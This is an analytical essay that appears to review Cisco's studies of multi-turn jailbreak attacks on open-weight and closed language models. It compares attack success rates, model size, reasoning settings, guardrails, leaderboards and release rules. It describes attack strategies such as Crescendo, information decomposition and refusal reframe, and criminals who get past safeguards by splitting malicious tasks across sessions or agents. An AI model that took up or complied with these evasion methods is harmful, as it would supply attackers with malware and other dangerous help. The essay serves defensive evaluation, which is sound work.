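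This undermines the use of gaps to classify developers. The 2025 gap of 33 points counted as evidence of OpenAI's stronger safety posture, but if the 2026 test had come first, its gap of 65 points would have put the same model close to Llama. The 2026 result doesn't put OpenAI in the capability-first group, because Conley did not rerun Llama or Qwen3, and a harder test might have raised their rates as well.

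The larger model was more resistant, which complicates the size explanation. All four multi-turn rates correspond to whole numbers out of 98, so Conley probably held 98 conversations with each model, or a multiple of 98. With 98 conversations per model, the 18-point difference between the standard models is unlikely to be chance. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, the 120b model was also slightly more resistant in all four categories.

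So smaller models aren't always harder to jailbreak. The two findings could both hold if some very small models can't complete a harmful task, while among models that can, extra capability helps a model recognize what an attacker is doing. The GPT-OSS pair is also a weak test of the pattern in the table above, because the two models have similar numbers of active parameters (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion).

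Cisco calls model size a "stronger determinant" of basic resistance than safeguard training. In multi-turn attacks, the two effects were about equal in magnitude but opposite in direction. Going from 20b to 120b lowered the multi-turn attack success rate by 18 percentage points for the standard models and 13 for the safeguard models. Safeguard training raised it by 17 points at the larger size and 12 at the smaller.

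That last comparison is better evidence that training matters than anything in the 2025 test, because the developer and the underlying model stay the same. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because the extra training had a safety purpose even though it left the models easier to jailbreak in chat. The models were not designed for chat, and OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the safeguard models recommends against using them for it. In OpenAI's own tests, the smaller safeguard model scored up to about 4 points below its standard counterpart on jailbreaks, while the larger one did about as well as its counterpart or slightly better.

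### One setting can matter as much as the developer

In their 2026 test, Conley and Chang found that xAI's closed model Grok 4.1 Fast was much harder to jailbreak with reasoning on than off. Its multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and its single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. They describe their study as "comparative rather than causal", but this comparison is better controlled than most because the developer, model and test were the same.

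The 45-point drop is nearly as large as the difference that Chang and colleagues attributed to developers' priorities. In the 2025 test, the three capability-first models averaged a multi-turn rate of 89%, and the two safety-first models averaged 33%. Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air can also run with or without reasoning, and Chang and colleagues don't say which setting they used. If they turned reasoning off for Qwen3, for example, some of its 73-point gap could come from that setting rather than from how Alibaba trained it. One result from one model isn't enough to estimate how much.

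Several developers have more than one model in the closed set, which allows a check that the 2025 test didn't. Anthropic's results suggest that the developer matters. Its five models range from the small Haiku line to the large Opus line, yet their multi-turn rates all fell between 11.16% and 16.20%. OpenAI's rates varied more. GPT-5.4's was 24.68%, about twice those of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%).

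Google's result is the hardest to reconcile with the original argument. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap of all 15 models, at 55 points. It was built and released differently from Gemma, but if Google's emphasis on safety kept Gemma's gap small, one would expect its flagship model to show some of the benefit too.

Developers' training choices surely affect how well their models resist attack, and the safeguard comparison shows an effect of about that kind. But the evidence that a developer's general attitude to safety predicts the result is poor. In 2025, the argument for this relied mostly on Gemma and GPT-OSS-20b. Gemma's result may be due in large part to its size, and Cisco's own later test did not reproduce GPT-OSS-20b's.

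### What would separate the explanations

Chang and colleagues left the comparison of different sizes within one model family for later. Gemma 3 would be the best family to start with, because Google describes the same general safety training for all four sizes. If the 27B model also failed in only about a quarter of conversations, size could not explain Gemma's advantage over Qwen3, which is only slightly larger than the 27B model. If it failed in 80%, the safety-first explanation would lose its main example.

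Cisco could do an easier check without running new attacks. It could go back to Gemma's conversations and count how often the model refused, how often it gave a harmless answer, and how often it tried to help and failed. It could also give the model harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty, spread over the same number of turns. If the model can't write a working program for an honest user over eight messages, its failure to write malware isn't evidence of better alignment.

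Cisco could measure the effect of reasoning by running the same attacks on Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Isolating the effect of training is harder, but outside researchers can do it with open-weight models. They could train one copy of a base model to refuse harmful single prompts and another to refuse them across whole conversations as well, then attack both. If the second copy had a much smaller gap between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates, that would be direct evidence for the mechanism Chang and colleagues propose.

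## What Chang and her colleagues recommend, and whether it works

Chang and her colleagues ask developers of open-weight models to make it harder for users to fine-tune the safeguards away, and organizations to find out what a developer prioritized before adopting its model. They don't oppose the release of open-weight models. Interviewed for IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks*, Chang said it was worthwhile to "develop an open community around this", so that developers know about the weaknesses when they build later versions. She also saw demand for models with strong safety baselines.

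Both requests are hard to act on. Chang and her co-authors name no method for protecting safeguards against fine-tuning, and there may not be a reliable one. According to a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, people can probably remove the safeguards of every open-weight model, which could make a dangerous release irreversible. Developers' priorities were a poor predictor of how well models resisted attacks in Cisco's later tests. A buyer would learn more by attacking the exact model it plans to use, with the same settings.

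### The 15 practices

Most of the advice is for organizations that build products on a model. The 2025 list has 15 practices, which fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Number | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the task | 3 | Write a system prompt for one specific use; word it so that users can't override it; limit what the application may do and connect to |
| Filter and monitor | 4 | Reject off-topic requests; check inputs and outputs for attacks; limit the rate of requests; log conversations where appropriate |
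| Train | 1 | Fine-tune the model to refuse requests involving copyrighted material or safety harms |
| Limit damage | 1 | Don't let the model's output trigger actions in other services that affect security |
| Reassess | 6 | Plan for worst-case conditions; consider how attackers might misuse the model; map trust boundaries; assess the application's risks; repeat the assessment; track new vulnerabilities |

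Much of this advice is ordinary security practice. Narrowing the task helps mainly because it makes attacks easier to notice. If a chatbot is meant to answer billing questions, a request for code is suspicious whatever the code does. But a system prompt is only more text for the model to follow, and attackers who can get a model to ignore its safety training may get it to ignore its system prompt just as easily.

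Limiting damage is the only approach in the table that still works after an attack has succeeded. It is also the hardest to reconcile with how companies now use these models because, taken literally, it would rule out many AI agents, whose purpose is to act on other systems. Requiring a person to approve risky actions would be a compromise. Chang told Help Net Security in 2026 that a rogue or misaligned agent could do more damage than a software flaw.

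Open weights let deployers fine-tune a model themselves. The listed fine-tuning practice covers which subjects to refuse, but not how to keep refusing over several turns. Extra training can also make a model easier to jailbreak, as happened with OpenAI's safeguard models.

Chang and her colleagues also recommend red-teaming, though not in the list. They want organizations to test a model repeatedly in its intended business use, preferably before launch.

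### Defending a whole conversation

None of the 15 practices mentions multi-turn attacks. In the executive summary, Chang and her colleagues recommend "context-aware guardrails" against them but don't explain how these would work. Joseph Perry, a manager at the consultancy MorganFranklin Cyber, suggested to IT Brew that deployers could use a monitoring model trained to recognize multi-turn attack patterns. He considered the problem unsolved and warned that blocking malicious actions one by one wouldn't work.

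The basic idea is to judge the conversation as a whole. A filter that reads each message separately is unlikely to catch information decomposition, because every part looks harmless, but one that reads the full conversation can assess the parts together. Against Crescendo, it can compare the latest request with the first one instead of the previous one. Refusal reframe should be the easiest strategy to spot, since the transcript contains the earlier refusal. Contextual ambiguity is harder because the attacker's purpose may stay unclear even when the filter reads the whole conversation.

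Filtering the model's answers is a useful complement. A filter can catch working malicious code in an answer regardless of how the attacker obtained it. Filtering fails when the harmful content is spread over several answers, unless the filter checks them together.

A guardrail that rereads the whole conversation at each turn processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges over ten turns, compared with 10 for a filter that checks each exchange once. More turns also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a harmless conversation 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). In practice the errors would overlap and the figure would be lower, but a guardrail that looks accurate on single prompts could still annoy many honest users.

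Testing a guardrail only on opening messages would be a mistake. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li test attackers who adapt over several rounds against defenders that treat each message as a fresh interaction. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the attack success rate was 0 to 1%. A deployer who ran only that test would have concluded that the defenders were almost perfect, without having tested them against an attacker who adapts.

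### The leaderboard

Cisco launched a public LLM Security Leaderboard in March 2026. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that half of a model's score comes from its resistance to single-turn attacks and half from its resistance to multi-turn attacks. Scores of 85 or more count as "Excellent", 70 to 84 as "Good", 50 to 69 as "Fair" and anything lower as "Poor".

Open-weight models did badly in the ranking at launch. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, two Mistral models, Magistral Small 2509 and Ministral 3 14b Instruct, came last. The bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Cohere and xAI, though xAI's Grok models in Cisco's closed-model test were proprietary. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI filled the top ten. Since Cisco ran the same kind of test on both groups, this is some evidence that the best closed models resist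 attack better than many open-weight ones. Part of the difference may come from filters that some hosting companies don't let testers switch off.

The score averages single-turn and multi-turn results, so it can hide a weakness against multi-turn attacks. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on single-turn attacks and 75.3 on multi-turn attacks. The average is 86.3, which counts as "Excellent", although nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. For a product that holds long conversations with strangers, the multi-turn score is more useful than the average.

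### Three rules for releases

In their 2026 report on closed models, Conley and Chang propose three rules for organizations that deploy models:

1. Publish the attack success rate for each of the five multi-turn strategies with every model release.
2. Consider holding a deployment if any of the weakest areas gets worse by more than 3 percentage points between releases.
3. Manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, in either direction.

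Breaking results down by strategy would help a deployer decide what its guardrails should look for, but it requires large tests. Conley and Chang had about 93 attacks per strategy for each model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points for rates near 50%.

The second rule covers the three prompt techniques and three types of content that succeeded most often in the single-turn test. That is an odd choice for a report arguing that single-turn results are not enough. A model could become much easier to jailbreak in conversation without triggering the rule.

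Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, which was 2.11 points. But comparing two releases involves two uncertain measurements, and if they are independent, the margin for the difference is √2 × 2.11, or almost exactly 3 points. The margin is wider for a single technique, which accounts for only some of the 2,006 prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, an unchanged model tested on a fresh sample would appear to get worse by more than 3 points roughly 30% of the time. Reusing the same prompts would reduce this problem.

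The third rule determines most of the results for the eight open-weight models from 2025. The table also shows how these models would score under the leaderboard's formula. These are not actual leaderboard scores, because Cisco used different tests in 2025.

| Model | Gap (points) | Review under the third rule? | Calculated score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.5 | Yes | 50.6 | Fair |
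| Mistral Large-2 | 70.8 | Yes | 42.6 | Poor |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.3 | Yes | 48.1 | Poor |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 61.6 | Yes | 51.1 | Fair |
| Phi-4 | 47.9 | Yes | 69.7 | Good, if rounded |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40.9 | Yes | 72.1 | Good |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 33.3 | Yes | 77.0 | Good |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 10.5 | No | 79.4 | Good |

The rule flags every open-weight model except Gemma, which still failed in about a quarter of conversations. It also flags eight of the 15 closed models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all. Nova 2 Lite deserves a review because it failed on a third of single prompts, but the rule flags it for the gap between its single-turn and multi-turn rates. A large gap means that one rate is a poor guide to the other, not that the model is unsafe. A simple fix would be to set a maximum for each rate.

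Conley and Chang also want developers to disclose how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. They suggest that buyers ask vendors for both single-turn and multi-turn results or commission their own tests. They note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act call for adversarial or robustness testing but don't specify whether it should include multi-turn conversations.

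### Do guardrails work?

None of Cisco's three tests compared a model with guardrails to the same model without them, and the closed-model test excluded system prompts and content filters. Cisco therefore has not shown how much guardrails, its main remedy, would help.

Chang told Help Net Security that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it," and that the base model sets the floor for what a production system can achieve. "Floor" is best understood here as a starting point, since a good filter can make a product safer than the model inside it. Even with a guardrail that stopped 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the choice of model would still matter a great deal. Llama's multi-turn attack success rate would fall from 87% to 26%, about where Gemma started with no guardrail, and Gemma's would fall to 8%.

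Attackers also adapt to guardrails, so a fixed percentage is too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, by tailoring their attacks to each one. Chang and colleagues cite this as a result about "adaptive multi-turn strategies", but the study compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, not single prompts with conversations. It supports their view that simple filters are not enough, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from the guardrails they recommend.

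A defense that attackers can break may still be worth having if breaking it is expensive. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber attacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

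FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses, which can include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. This is the best evidence here for the layered approach that Cisco recommends, but it is indirect, because FAR.AI compared finished products without testing each layer separately. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. An expert could find far more jailbreaks, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out of the test.

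Evidence from actual criminals is less encouraging. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that malicious users of AI coding tools had left behind. Talos found that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Attackers rarely needed sophisticated methods. Many claimed to own the systems they were targeting, and others split a risky project across several sessions and files.

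Splitting work this way is the same idea as information decomposition, except that no single conversation contains all the parts, so a guardrail that reads one whole conversation would miss it. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents so that none had the full objective. To catch this, a provider would have to connect activity across sessions, and probably across accounts. That requires keeping more data about all users, including honest ones, and it still wouldn't help if the attacker spread the work over several providers.

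The Talos findings don't show how often guardrails fail, because the logs come from people already using AI for malicious or questionable work, and anyone who gave up after a few refusals would have left much less to find. Talos also uses "guardrails" loosely. Many of its examples involve a model agreeing or refusing to help, so they may be better evidence about built-in safeguards than about separate filters.

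Cisco is well placed to produce better evidence. It could repeat its multi-turn attacks on the same models with its own guardrails switched on, let the attacker adapt to them, and report how far the success rate falls. It would also need to report how many harmless conversations the guardrails block, because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

### Two kinds of attacker

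Whether this advice helps depends on who controls the model. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on Llama, a malicious customer can only send it messages. The bank can filter and log those messages and the replies, limit how quickly the customer can send more, or close the account. Nearly all of the 15 practices are for this situation, and the multi-turn success rate is a sensible measure of the risk before the bank adds its own protection.

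If the attacker downloads Llama and runs it at home, nobody else can add a filter or read the logs, and none of the 15 practices applies unless the attacker chooses to follow it. Only the model's built-in safeguards are left. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that a recent open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. An attacker with that much control has little need for a multi-turn jailbreak, so a low multi-turn success rate is not very reassuring.

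The first kind of attacker can become the second. In one case Cisco Talos describes, a criminal whose model refused a task switched to an uncensored model, which completed it. A bank's guardrails can still protect the bank, but they can't stop someone from getting the same harmful help elsewhere. That risk depends on what developers do before they release the weights, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data or not publishing the most capable models.

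### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells the kind of product it recommends, in the same AI Defense line as its testing tool. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 paper, the findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". In a 2026 blog post, Conley and Chang argue that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" and say that their findings help inform AI Defense.

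Cisco's interest in selling protection doesn't make its measurements wrong. Other researchers also found that organized conversations succeed far more often than single requests, and Cisco published results that don't suit a simple sales pitch. For example, attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. The concern is the choices outsiders can't check, such as the private prompts and the automated scoring, because a company that sells protection has little reason to notice when those choices make the danger look bigger.

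Cisco's commercial interest matters more for the recommendations. Two of the 15 practices specifically call for "third-party" guardrails. A filter that works with any model is a reasonable technical choice, because a deployer can keep it when changing models, and a separate filter may catch mistakes that the model misses. But deployers don't have to pay for one, since several developers offer guard models as free downloads. Cisco has published no comparison showing that its own guardrails work better.

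Cisco's results also support an easier first step, choosing a more resistant model. Within both the open-weight and closed groups, the highest and lowest multi-turn attack success rates were more than 65 percentage points apart.
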